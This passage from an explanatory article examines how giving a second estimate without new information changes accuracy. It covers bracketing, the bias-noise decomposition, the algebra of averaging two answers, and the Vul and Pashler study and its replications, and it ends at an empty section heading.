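# Answering the same estimation question twice: how repetition changes accuracy without new information

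## What can change when a person answers the same question again

People who answer the same estimation question twice often give two different numbers, even when they have learned nothing in between. Psychologists study these pairs partly to learn about memory and judgment. The pairs are also useful in practice because the average of one person's two answers, the *within-person average*, tends to be closer to the truth than either answer alone. Researchers call this "the crowd within" or "the wisdom of the inner crowd", after the older finding that the average of many people's guesses is usually closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. Whether the second answer is more accurate than the first is a separate question, as is what happens when a whole crowd answers twice.

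In several of the laboratory studies, participants estimate what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. The correct answer is about 32 percent, though the figure has changed a little over the years. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, scored answers against 32.3, while the experiment they were repeating had used 30.3. Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023), in *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, looked the figure up again in August 2022 and got 32.31.

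Suppose the correct answer is 32. If someone says 20 and later says 50, the first answer is 12 points too low and the second is 18 points too high, but their average, 35, is off by only 3. If someone else says 50 and later says 60, the average is 55, which is off by 23 and so less accurate than the first answer, which was off by 18. If that person had said 60 first and then 50, the average would be more accurate than the first answer but less accurate than the second.

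| First answer | Second answer | Average | Miss of first | Miss of second | Miss of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 35 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| 50 | 60 | 55 | 18 | 28 | 23 |
| 60 | 50 | 55 | 28 | 18 | 23 |
| 20 | 75 | 47.5 | 12 | 43 | 15.5 |

### Answers on opposite sides of the truth

Larrick and Soll, in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), call it *bracketing* when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. The error of the average is then always smaller than the average of the two errors. When both estimates fall on the same side, the error of the average equals the average of the two errors, so averaging does no better in the long run than picking one of the two at random.

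The average of two answers can beat a coin toss between them and still be less accurate than the first answer. In the last row of the table, the answers 20 and 75 fall on either side of the truth, but their average is further from it than 20 is. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) gives the exact condition for averaging to improve on the first answer. The second answer must lie between the first answer and a point on the other side of the truth that is three times as far from the truth as the first answer. If the first answer is 20, the second must be above 20 and below 68. If the first answer is 50, the lower limit is minus 22, so any percentage below 50 will help.

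Two answers from one person usually fall on the same side of the true value. Herzog and Hertwig asked students to date historical events, and when students simply answered again, their two answers bracketed the true date only 7.9% of the time. First answers from two different students did so 17.6% of the time. In *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025) found higher rates, between 18% and 22% across three experiments, for people who simply guessed again. They had told those people not to repeat their first answer, which may explain part of the gap, but it is hard to say how much because their questions also asked for percentages instead of dates.

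Even when two answers bracket the truth, their average can be less accurate than the first answer. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024), people estimated quantities such as the lifespan and brain weight of animals. The average was closer than the first answer in 70.6% of the pairs that bracketed the truth. In the other 29.4%, the second answer overshot so far that averaging increased the error. Some participants followed special instructions for rethinking their answers, but the split was much the same among those who just answered again without seeing their first answer.

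### What "no new information" leaves open

"No new information" means that the person receives no outside information between answers, such as advice, feedback, other people's estimates or search results. Steegen and colleagues asked their students afterwards whether they had looked anything up, and dropped the three who said yes. A *repetition effect* is any change in accuracy that comes from answering again under these conditions. The person's mind can still differ between the two answers in at least three ways.

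The first is *retrieval*, which means recalling something from memory when the question comes up. Someone may at first think only of the airports in Atlanta and Chicago, then remember the small-town airfields the second time and raise the answer. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, give the example of estimating the number of hairs on a human head. A person guesses how densely hair grows and how much of the head it covers, and multiplies the two. Later, without learning anything new, the same person wonders whether the density was too low, revises it, and gets a different total.

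People may recall more on a later attempt. In *Boosting hypermnesia with a cued-recall test format*, Hirsch, Kliegl and Bäuml (2026) say that recall of studied material typically rises over successive tests, even when nobody corrects the answers. *The repetition of errors in recall* describes an early case in which a school inspector named Ballard had children write out a half-learned poem, came back unannounced a few days later, and found up to 20% more lines correct. The same review calls the effect fragile and difficult to replicate. The effect also concerns material that people had studied, and hardly anyone has memorised the airport figure. For a question like that, better recall gives a person more to base a guess on, which may or may not improve the guess.

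A person may also remember their first answer, which leads to *anchoring*, where a number already in mind pulls a later estimate toward it. For example, someone who first said 20 might start from 20 the second time and move only to 25. Herzog and Hertwig think this pull is hard to escape, and expect the errors in one person's repeated estimates never to be as independent as the errors of different people. A strong anchor makes bracketing less likely because the second answer rarely moves far enough to land on the other side of the true value. Forgetting the first answer should weaken the anchor, so some experimenters wait weeks before asking again.

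*Priming* occurs when something a person has just encountered changes what comes to mind. The quiz with the airport question also includes one about India's share of the world's roads, and Steegen and colleagues shuffled the questions for each pass. A student could therefore see the airport question right after the one about India on one pass but not on the other. Thinking about India may make the rest of the world seem bigger and the American share of airports smaller, even though the student has learned nothing about airports.

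The wording of the request can also matter. Steegen and colleagues asked for a second, *different* guess, so a student who had correctly answered 32 and wanted to keep that answer had to give a wrong one. Gomilsek and colleagues told people in their control groups that the second answer could be identical to the first. Both procedures ask the question twice without adding information, but they test slightly different things.

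### Bias, noise and how to score an answer

Suppose a person answers the airport question on five widely spaced occasions and says 46, 53, 49, 55 and 47. The average is 50. The 18 points between 50 and the truth are that person's *bias*, the part of the error that stays the same from one answer to the next. The scatter around 50 is *noise*, the part that varies. Averaging the five answers gets rid of the scatter and leaves all 18 points of bias where they were. (Five answers give only an estimate of the bias, of course.)

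An answer can have a reason behind it and still be noise in this sense. If the person said 55 on the day the small airfields came to mind, the 55 counts as noise because that reason was absent on the other days. Herzog and Hertwig assume in their 2009 paper that a person who simply answers again will draw on roughly the same knowledge, so the systematic part of the error barely changes and only the random part varies. If second answers all shift in the same direction, though, the bias has changed.

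A crowd also has a bias, distinct from personal bias, which is the error that remains when many people's answers are averaged. Van de Calseyde and Efendić give the example of a question whose answer is 55%, where nearly everyone believes it is around 20%. This crowd has a large bias, and adding more people will not change it. But if one person is always 18 points too high and another always 18 points too low, each has a large personal bias, while the average of their answers has none.

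*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a model of how groups of judges make decisions, uses "bias" for everything that stays with a judge and "noise" for what arises afresh at each judgment. As Arbuzov points out, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues count a judge's lasting quirks as noise because they vary from judge to judge. Averaging one person's answers doesn't remove these quirks. Arbuzov's usage fits repeated answers better, since it classes everything that remains after such averaging as bias.

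The usual score for accuracy is the *mean squared error*, which is the average of the squared distances between each answer and the truth. Lower is better. Squaring gives large misses more weight. Someone who misses two questions by 9 points each scores 81, while someone who misses one by 3 and the other by 15 scores 117, although both miss by 9 on average. Squaring also makes averaging two answers look somewhat better than plain distances do. If the truth is 32, the answers 50 and 60 have squared errors of 324 and 784, which average 554, while their average of 55 has a squared error of 529. Even though both answers are too high, averaging them scores slightly better than picking one at random, but still far worse than keeping the first answer.

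### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Asking twice helps" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can mean that the second answer is more accurate than the first, or that the average of a person's two answers is more accurate than either one. For a group, it can mean that the combined estimate (usually the mean or median of everyone's answers) is more accurate in a later round than in the first.

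Steegen and colleagues found that when students answered twice in one sitting, their second answers were less accurate than their first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either. The mean squared error was 589 for first answers, 615 for second answers and 541 for the average. Compared with the first answer alone, averaging reduced the typical error very roughly from 24 to 23 percentage points, a real but small gain.

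A face-matching study found a similar result, though the parallel is loose because nobody was estimating a number. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), 113 people judged the same 80 pairs of photographs three times in one session, deciding each time whether the two faces belonged to the same person. Performance did not change from one round to the next, but each person's combined judgments were better than their judgments in any single round.

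The difference between a more accurate second answer and a more accurate average is easy to miss in popular accounts. Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think* reports that people could improve their estimates by doubting their first answer, guessing again and averaging the two. It mentions in parentheses near the end that the second answers were no better than the first.

A second answer can also be more accurate than the average of the two. If the correct answer is 32 and someone says 60 and then 36, the second answer misses by 4 and the average, 48, misses by 16. If most people improved like that, second answers would be better than first ones, and averaging would lose much of the improvement.

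When a crowd answers again, *individual error* (how far each person is from the truth, on average) can fall while *crowd error* (how far their combined estimate is from the truth) rises, or the reverse. Suppose the true value is 32 and two people estimate 12 and 52. Each misses by 20, but their mean is exactly right. If they then answer 25 and 45, both have improved and individual error drops to 10, but their mean is now 35, so crowd error rises from 0 to 3. If they instead start at 40 and 50 and move to 10 and 54, both get worse, but crowd error falls to 0.

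Averaging each person's two answers can also make individual estimates more accurate without improving the crowd's mean much. If everyone averages their two answers, the mean of those averages is the midpoint between the crowd's first-round and second-round means. In a large crowd, most of the noise has already cancelled out between people, so a second round may have little left to remove.

### Why repetition matters in other studies

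In many studies of advice and group judgment, people answer a question, are given something to consider, and answer again. In the first study of *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, for example, 500 people answered eight estimation questions alone, discussed four of them in chatrooms in groups of four, and then repeated the individual stage. By the time they gave their final answers to the discussed questions, they had both talked about them and answered them once before.

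Suppose people in a study estimate, discuss, and estimate again, and their typical error falls from 20 points to 17. If answering again without discussion would have raised the error to 21, the discussion reduced it by 4 points, and the before-and-after comparison understates its effect. If better recall alone would have lowered the error to 18, the discussion reduced it by only 1 point. Telling these cases apart requires a *repetition-only control*, a group that answers in every round without seeing anyone else's answers.

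## What statistical theory predicts for a second answer

Whether the average of two answers is more accurate than the first answer depends on how much less accurate the second is and how far apart the two are. The exact relation follows from school algebra. Different assumptions about how people arrive at a second answer lead to quite different predictions, and under one assumption the second answer is more accurate than both the first and the average.

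### The gain from averaging

Call the errors of the two answers a and b, with a minus sign if the answer is too low. The error of the average is (a + b)/2, and its square is

(a² + 2ab + b²)/4.

The gap between the answers is a − b, because the truth cancels out, and its square is a² − 2ab + b². So 2ab equals a² + b² minus the squared gap. Putting that into the first expression gives

squared error of the average = (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4.

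The squared error of the average equals the mean of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between the answers. If the truth is 32 and the answers are 20 and 50, the squared errors are 144 and 324, with a mean of 234. The gap is 30, and a quarter of its square is 225. Subtracting 225 from 234 leaves 9, which is the squared error of the average, since 35 misses the truth by 3.

This is the two-answer case of a more general identity that *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a paper on pooling forecasts from several AI models, credits to Krogh and Vedelsby. The two-answer case holds for any two numbers, even if their errors are dependent or biased, so it also holds for means over many pairs of answers.

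A squared gap is never negative, so the average scores at least as well as a coin toss between the two answers. Davis-Stober and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, use a comparison of this kind to define a wise crowd, one whose combined judgment has a lower expected squared error than a randomly chosen member's. But a person who could simply have kept the first answer needs a stricter test. Write E₁ and E₂ for the mean squared errors of the first and second answers and G for the mean squared gap. Averaging beats the first answer only if

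(E₁ + E₂)/2 − G/4 < E₁, which simplifies to E₂ − E₁ < G/2.

Averaging in a second answer can therefore reduce error even if that answer is worse than the first, as long as its extra error is less than half the mean squared gap between the two. Steegen and colleagues measured errors of 589 for the first answer, 615 for the second and 541 for the average, which imply a mean squared gap of about 244. The second answer's extra error was 26, far below the limit of 122.

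If the second answer is more accurate, averaging the two improves on it only if the first answer's mean squared error exceeds the second's by less than half the mean squared gap between the answers.

Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*, describe a similar trade-off using the ratio of the two errors and the rate at which the answers bracket the truth. If a person's first and second answers are about equally accurate and bracket the truth often enough, averaging every pair beats even someone who always knows which set of answers is better overall. (Someone who knew the better answer to each separate question could still do better than averaging.)

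### Three ways to arrive at a second answer

Suppose a person's answers to a question have a bias of 10 points and noise with a variance of 400, so they typically fall about 20 points from their own mean. Rauhut and Lorenz (2011), in *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*, prove that mean squared error equals the variance plus the squared bias. The first answer's mean squared error is therefore 400 + 100 = 500. The second answer's error depends on how the person arrives at it.

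**Added noise.** The person produces the second answer by nudging the first up or down at random, with a variance of 100. This raises the mean squared error from 500 to 600. The average contains half of the nudge, and halving a random quantity cuts its variance to a quarter, so the average's error is 525. Averaging can never improve on the first answer here, whatever the size of the nudge, because the second answer's extra error equals the mean squared gap between the two answers. Averaging helps only when the extra error is less than half the mean squared gap.

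Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, explain that people who stop to consider whether their first guess was too high or too low may realise that they have no idea, and pick a direction at random. Half of them then move the wrong way, and some of the others go too far. In Gaertig and Simmons's example of an unbiased guesser, averaging the two guesses has a 0.44 chance of improving on the first, compared with 0.64 for a guesser who starts afresh.

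In an **independent draw**, the person forgets the first answer and produces a new one in the same way. The new answer's error is again 500, so second answers are no better than first answers on the whole, although people who started far off will tend to come closer (regression to the mean). The two answers share the bias but not the noise, so averaging them halves the noise variance and reduces the error to 300 (100 from bias and 200 from noise).

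With more answers, the error of the average keeps falling, to 233 for three, 200 for four and 180 for five, but it never drops below the squared bias of 100. Researchers can test the model by checking whether the error ever rises as they add answers, since the model predicts that it won't. Rauhut and Lorenz asked people for five answers to each question and found that for some questions the average got worse as they included more answers. They concluded that people were not drawing independently from a stable set of possible answers.

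Draws made close together may also share some of their noise, perhaps because the person still has the same facts in mind. Arbuzov gives the variance of an average of k equally noisy answers as the variance of one answer times ρ + (1 − ρ)/k, where ρ is the correlation between their noise. If ρ is 0.5, averaging two answers lowers the error only to 400, and averaging more can't lower it below 300. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) let this correlation fade as the delay between answers grows, so that the errors approach those of independent draws.

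In **blending**, the person averages a fresh estimate with their first answer, giving the first answer weight w and the fresh estimate weight 1 − w. If the first answer was 20 and the fresh estimate is 50, the second answer is 26 when w = 0.8 and 44 when w = 0.2. This is a simple model of anchoring on one's own first answer.

Both draws have a bias of 10, so their blend does too. The blend has less noise because the draws are independent and their errors partly cancel. The variance of a weighted sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. For w = 0.8 this gives 400 × (0.64 + 0.04) = 272, and adding the squared bias of 100 brings the second answer's error to 372. Swapping the weights leaves the sum unchanged, so w = 0.2 also gives 372.

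The averages differ, though. Averaging the first answer with the blend gives the first answer a weight of (1 + w)/2 and the fresh draw a weight of (1 − w)/2. For w = 0.8, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the error is 428. For w = 0.2, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the error is 308.

| How the second answer arises | Mean squared gap | Error of first | Error of second | Error of average | Most accurate |
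|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer plus noise | 100 | 500 | 600 | 525 | First |
| Independent draw | 800 | 500 | 500 | 300 | Average |
| Blend, w = 0.8 | 32 | 500 | 372 | 428 | Second |
| Blend, w = 0.2 | 512 | 500 | 372 | 308 | Average |

The second answer can be more accurate than the average of the two answers. Combining two equally noisy draws gives the smallest error when each has a weight of one half. The first draw has a weight of w in the second answer and (1 + w)/2 in the average. At w = 1/3, these weights are one third and two thirds, which are equally far from one half, so both errors are 322. When w is between 1/3 and 1, the second answer is closer to an even split, and averaging it with the first answer increases the error. At w = 1, the person repeats the first answer, so the first answer, the second answer and the average all have the same error. The second answer is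 most accurate at w = 1/2, where its error is 300 and the average's is 350.

So anchoring on one's first answer can by itself make later answers more accurate, even if the person remembers no new facts about airports. The person has already done in their head some of the averaging that a researcher would otherwise do afterwards. If each new answer gives the previous answer a weight of 0.8 and a fresh draw a weight of 0.2, the errors of the first five answers are 500, 372, 290, 238 and 204. A researcher could easily mistake this steady improvement for learning.

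A strong correlation between the two answers doesn't show which model is right. With the numbers above, the noise in the two answers has a correlation of 0.89 when the person nudges the first answer at random and 0.97 when the person blends with w = 0.8. Yet the second answer is worse than the first after a random nudge and better after blending.

### When the second attempt is noisier

The fresh draw may well be worse than the first, though the blending model has so far assumed that the two are equally good. People may have used their best idea the first time, and Rauhut and Lorenz suggest that people who must answer repeatedly may produce progressively wilder guesses.

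Suppose the fresh draw still has a bias of 10, but its noise variance is 1,600 instead of 400, so it typically scatters by 40 points rather than 20. The result then depends heavily on how much weight the person gives the first answer.

| Weight on the first answer | Error of first | Error of second | Error of average | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 1,140 | 500 | First and average tie, second last |
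| 0.5 | 500 | 600 | 425 | Average, first, second |
| 0.8 | 500 | 420 | 440 | Second, average, first |

With equally noisy draws, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the first answer gave second answers of the same accuracy. With the noisier second draw, the weakly anchored answer has more than twice the error of the first, while the strongly anchored one is still an improvement. A person whose second draw is noisier than the first is therefore safer staying close to the first answer.

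Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, derive the weights for someone who mixes their own opinion with a group's. The same algebra applies to a person's first and later answers. The best weight on the first answer is the noise variance of the fresh draw divided by the sum of both variances. Here that is 1,600/2,000, or 0.8, so the last row of the table shows the most accurate blend. The second answer is more accurate than the first only if the weight is above 0.6, and more accurate than the average of the two only if it is above about 0.73, compared with one third before.

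Even a noisy fresh draw can still help if its noise is independent and it gets a small enough weight. But a simple average weights both answers equally, however noisy they are. If the person ignored the first answer completely and made this noisier draw, the average would have an error of 600, and keeping the first answer would be better.

### From one person to a crowd

The identity for two answers extends to any number of people:

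average individual squared error = crowd squared error + diversity.

Crowd squared error is the squared distance between the crowd's mean and the truth, and *diversity* is the variance of the answers within the crowd in one round. If the truth is 32 and three people answer 20, 40 and 60, their mean of 40 has a squared error of 64. The diversity is (400 + 0 + 400)/3, or about 267. The sum of the two, about 331, equals the mean of the three individual squared errors, 144, 64 and 784. With only two answers, the diversity is a quarter of the squared difference between them, which gives the earlier identity.

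Pilgrim and Becker subtract one round from another to show that the change in individual error equals the change in crowd error plus the change in diversity. If answers move closer together while their mean stays the same, individual error must fall by exactly as much as diversity does. This holds whether people moved because they saw each other's estimates or because each blended a first answer with a fresh one.

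To estimate how much a second round helps a crowd, we can split each person's error, as van Dolder and van den Assem do, into a bias that everyone shares, a personal bias, and noise. Suppose the shared bias is 6 points and personal biases vary around it with a variance of 64. The average squared bias is then 36 + 64 = 100, as before, and the noise variance is again 400. The mean of n people's answers has an expected squared error of 36 + 464/n, because the personal biases and the noise average out across people. Now suppose everyone answers again by blending their first answer with an equally noisy fresh draw, using w = 0.8.

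| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual error | 500 | 372 |
| Crowd error, 10 people | 82.4 | 69.6 |
| Crowd error, 1,000 people | 36.5 | 36.3 |

Individual error falls by about a quarter in both crowds, but crowd error falls noticeably only in the small crowd, because averaging across people had already cancelled most of the noise in the large one.

In this example, averaging unlimited independent answers from one person still leaves a squared bias of 100, about the same error as averaging single answers from seven people. Seven is a high figure because the example assumes a lot of noise and little personal bias. In the guessing contests that van Dolder and van den Assem analysed, personal bias was larger than noise, and the equivalent was closer to one and a half people.

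Arbuzov uses this comparison in reverse to estimate the noise. If noise makes up a share s of a person's own error (excluding the bias everyone shares), two answers from that person with independent noise are worth 1/(1 − s/2) people. From measurements by the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, Arbuzov calculates that noise made up at least 20% of that error when people answered again immediately, and at least 49% when they answered again after three weeks. These are lower bounds because answers given close together probably share some noise.

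More diversity does not necessarily make a crowd more accurate. Crowd error equals individual error minus diversity, but individual error may change along with diversity, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out. If everyone in the example adds random noise with a variance of 100 to their first answer, diversity and individual error both rise by about 100, and a large crowd's mean stays where it was. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a case in which diversity more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that crowd error and diversity tended to rise together in actual estimates.

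### When a second round does move the crowd

A large crowd's mean will change if people's second thoughts move their estimates in the same direction. Suppose everyone in the crowd of 1,000 blends as before but also ends up 4 points higher. The shared bias grows from 6 to 10, and crowd error rises from 36.5 to 100.3. Individual error still falls, from 500 to 436, because the reduction in noise outweighs the extra bias. If everyone instead ended up 4 points lower, the shared bias would be 2 and crowd error would fall to about 4.

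The shift can differ between people, since only its average affects the mean. The way the researcher asks can cause a shift. Gaertig and Simmons found that when people had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low, their second guess was more often further out in the same direction. If most first guesses are already on one side of the scale, this could move the crowd's mean further toward that side.

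People can also share noise, for instance if they have all just answered the same preceding question. By Arbuzov's formula, a correlation of 0.1 between people's noise would leave a variance of 40 in the crowd's mean, however many people took part. The error of a very large crowd would then be 76 instead of 36. If the shared noise were independent in the second round, averaging the two rounds would reduce the error to 56, so a second round would be worthwhile even for a crowd of thousands.

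Skewed answers cause a different problem. When people estimate a quantity that could be in the hundreds or the millions, most answers may be too low while a few are enormous. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked people for the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometre. The arithmetic mean of the first answers was 2,644, but the median was 130 and the *geometric mean* was 132. The geometric mean is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting the result back, so an answer ten times too high cancels one ten times too low.

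Suppose the truth is 100 and a large crowd is split evenly between answers of 10 and 1,000. The arithmetic mean is 505 and the geometric mean is exactly right. For the second round, everyone makes an independent fresh draw and blends it equally with their first answer. What happens next depends on how they blend:

- If they think in proportions, the halfway point between 10 and 1,000 is 100. A quarter of the crowd now says 10, half says 100 and a quarter says 1,000. The arithmetic mean falls to 302.5 and the geometric mean stays at 100.
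- If they think in plain differences, the halfway point is 505. The arithmetic mean stays at 505, and the geometric mean rises from 100 to about 225.

This crowd's accuracy improves a great deal by one measure or gets worse by another, even though nobody in it has learned anything. Researchers who expect proportional errors therefore often take logarithms before analysing the data. Lorenz and colleagues note that the crowd equation still holds on that scale, with the geometric mean replacing the arithmetic mean.

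No such equation holds for the median. If the truth is 32 and three people answer 20, 20 and 32, the median has a squared error of 144, while the average individual squared error is 96. The median can also move when the mean doesn't. Suppose 60% of a large crowd give answers scattered around 30 and the other 40% around 80, so the mean is 50. If the noise in each group is normally distributed with variance 400, the median is about 47. If blending with w = 0.8 cuts that variance to 272, the median falls to about 45.

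## Laboratory experiments that ask twice

Much of the research on repeated estimates goes back to *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), an experiment by the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler. Online, 428 people answered eight percentage questions, including the airport question and one about how much of its own oil Saudi Arabia consumes. Vul and Pashler then asked them, without warning, for a second, different guess at each question. They asked 255 people right after the first round (the immediate group) and the other 173 three weeks later (the delayed group).

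Steegen and colleagues later obtained the raw data and tabulated the mean squared errors. In the immediate group, the error was 555 for first answers, 638 for second answers and 508 for the average of the two. In the delayed group, the figures were 542, 610 and 447. Compared with first answers, averaging therefore reduced the typical error from about 23.6 to 22.5 percentage points in the immediate group, and from 23.3 to 21.1 in the delayed group.

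Second answers were worse than first answers in both groups, so replacing the first answer with the second would, on the whole, have reduced accuracy. The gain from averaging is also unlikely to have come from people looking things up between rounds, because that should have made their second answers better.

The t-values in the original article are too small. A t-value is a difference divided by its standard error, so a difference with a larger t-value is harder to attribute to chance. Vul and Pashler discovered the mistake when Steegen and colleagues contacted them. For the comparison of the average with the first answer, the correct values are 4.41 in the immediate group and 6.22 in the delayed group. For the comparison between the two groups, the correct value is 2.68 rather than the published 2.12. The conclusions stay the same, and the evidence for them is slightly stronger.

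### How much a second guess is worth

Vul and Pashler also compared a second guess with a guess from someone else. They calculated how the error falls as more people's answers are averaged, then found how many people's answers must be averaged to match the accuracy of one person's two answers. The result was 1.11 people for the immediate group and 1.32 for the delayed group. The first answer counts as one person, so an immediate second guess was equivalent to 0.11 of another person's guess, and a second guess after three weeks was equivalent to 0.32.

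A second guess gave about a fifth of the benefit of asking someone else. That is more than the 0.11 figure might suggest, because the error falls fastest over the first few people. The error of an average of n people is v/n + b, where v is the variance between people and b is the crowd's squared bias. If one answer has an error of 555 and 1.11 answers have an error of 508, v must be about 470 and b about 80. Averaging with a stranger would then have reduced the error to roughly 320, a gain of about 235, compared with 47 from the person's own second guess. For the delayed group, the same calculation gives a gain of 95 from the second guess and about 195 from a stranger, so a second guess after three weeks was nearly half as good as asking someone else.

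### The replication

Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven, after publicly registering their method and analysis. One group of 471 students answered twice in one sitting, and another 140 gave their second answers three weeks after their first. In both groups, the average of the two answers was more accurate than either answer alone. In the three-week group, the error was 517 for the first answers, 589 for the second and 467 for the average.

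Two other datasets allow the same comparison for immediate second answers, one from Hourihan and Benjamin (2010), who also studied memory span, and one from unpublished work by Sachin Banker and John McCoy. The errors in the table are from Steegen and colleagues. The typical gap is the root mean square difference between a person's two answers, calculated from the three errors using the averaging identity.

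| Study | People | First | Second | Average | Typical gap | Gain over first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 19 | 47 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 23 | 95 |
| Hourihan and Benjamin, at once | 170 | 502 | 565 | 484 | 14 | 18 |
| Banker and McCoy, at once | 201 | 463 | 509 | 452 | 12 | 11 |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 16 | 48 |
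| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 19 | 50 |

(A minority of Hourihan and Benjamin's participants waited for up to an hour.)

In every row, the average is the most accurate and the second answer is the least accurate. The gain varies a lot, and Banker and McCoy's gain of 11 could be chance (p = 0.09). The two smallest gains are in the studies with the two smallest gaps, where people changed their answers less, so averaging had less error to cancel.

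On its own, the replication is weak evidence that an immediate second answer is worse than the first. The difference of 26 is statistically significant (p = 0.025), but Steegen and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It slightly favoured no difference, by 2.2 to 1. The other three immediate datasets strengthen the case, with second answers worse by 83, 63 and 46.

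The students in Leuven answered the original eight questions in Dutch, so the replication didn't test new questions. With only eight, a single question can noticeably affect the result. One asked what share of the world's telephone lines were in China, the United States and the European Union. Vul and Pashler scored answers against 72.4%, and Steegen and colleagues used an updated figure of 54.8%. A guess of 55% would have been off by about 17 points in the first study and by almost nothing in the second.

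### Whether waiting helps

In Vul and Pashler's study, averaging the two answers reduced mean squared error by 95 in the delayed group, about twice the reduction of 47 in the immediate group. In the replication, the reductions were 50 and 48. The gain over the first answer equals a quarter of the mean squared gap between the two answers, minus half of the second answer's extra mean squared error relative to the first, so the discrepancy between the studies must come from one or both of these terms.

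| Study | Quarter of squared gap | Half of extra error | Gain over first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 88.5 | 41.5 | 47 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 129 | 34 | 95 |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 61 | 13 | 48 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 86 | 36 | 50 |

In both studies, second answers were further from the first after three weeks than when given immediately, as one would expect if people had partly forgotten their first answer. The typical gap rose from about 19 to 23 points in the original study and from about 16 to 19 in the replication. In the original, the second answers were worse than the first by slightly less after the delay than immediately, so the wider gap translated fully into a larger gain. In the replication, they were 72 worse than the first answers after the delay, compared with 26 immediately, which cancelled nearly all the benefit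 of the wider gap.

The result surprised Steegen and colleagues, who then compared the average with the second answer instead. The gain over the second answer did grow with the delay, from 73 to 121 in the replication and from 131 to 164 in Vul and Pashler's data, though the latter increase could be chance. However, a worse second answer also raises this gain, and that accounts for about half of the growth in the replication. Someone deciding whether to wait three weeks already has a first answer, so the gain over the first answer is the one that matters to them.

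Later accounts tend to omit this detail. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, cite the replication as confirming the benefit of a delay, but it did so only for the comparison with the second answer. FORRT's *Measuring the Crowd Within*, in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication as "successful". That label is correct for averaging but does not cover the delay.

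The replication can't isolate the effect of waiting either, because the two groups differed in other ways. The immediate group answered in supervised sessions for course credit, while the delayed group answered online for a chance to win cinema tickets and was nearly three years older on average. The delayed group's first answers were already more accurate, 517 against 589. Of the 231 students who started, 171 came back for the second session, and they may have been more conscientious than those who didn't.

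Together, the two studies don't settle whether waiting increases the gain over the first answer. Waiting added 48 to that gain in the original and 2 in the replication. A rough calculation from the published statistics, weighting each figure by its precision, gives a combined estimate of about 17, with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to 36. In the face-matching experiments, Carragher and Hancock found that leaving days instead of minutes between rounds did not significantly increase the gain from combining a person's judgments.

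### Asking more than twice

Rauhut and Lorenz object to extending Vul and Pashler's measure by counting every additional guess as 0.11 of another person, because a person's bias remains however often they answer. Under that extension, ten guesses would be worth about two people, a hundred guesses would be worth about twelve, and one person could match a crowd of any size by guessing enough times.

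Rauhut and Lorenz ran their experiment at ETH Zürich with 144 participants, who knew from the start that they would answer each question five times and could repeat an earlier answer. The six questions were about quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and 48 people answered each one. Because a few answers were enormous, Rauhut and Lorenz measured errors on a logarithmic scale.

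Two answers from one person were worth 1.10 people, almost exactly Vul and Pashler's figure for immediate guesses. With five answers, each additional one was worth only 0.05 of a person on average, and Rauhut and Lorenz estimate that an unlimited number would be worth 1.28 people. The curve they fitted to the squared errors is 0.88/T + 3.11, where T is the number of answers. It falls from 3.99 for one answer to 3.55 for two and 3.29 for five. On this curve, the second answer provides half of the total possible improvement, and unlimited answers would reduce the squared error by only 22%.

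The results differed widely between questions. Asking one person endlessly would have been as accurate as asking 2.7 people once each about Switzerland's population density, and 2.2 people about the length of the border. For the growth of Zürich's population and the number of murders, the figure was only about one, so the extra answers did not improve accuracy. For another crime question it was 0.88, so people would have done better to stop after their first answer. With 48 people per question, chance may account for some of this variation.

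Participants also had a financial reason to vary their answers. Every answer within 40% of the truth earned money, and closer answers earned more. Someone who thought the population density was either 100 or 300 could give both figures and be fairly confident of earning something. Rauhut and Lorenz acknowledge that the payments may have had this effect. If so, some of the spread in the answers came from hedging rather than from changes in what people believed.

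### Where averaging gains little or nothing

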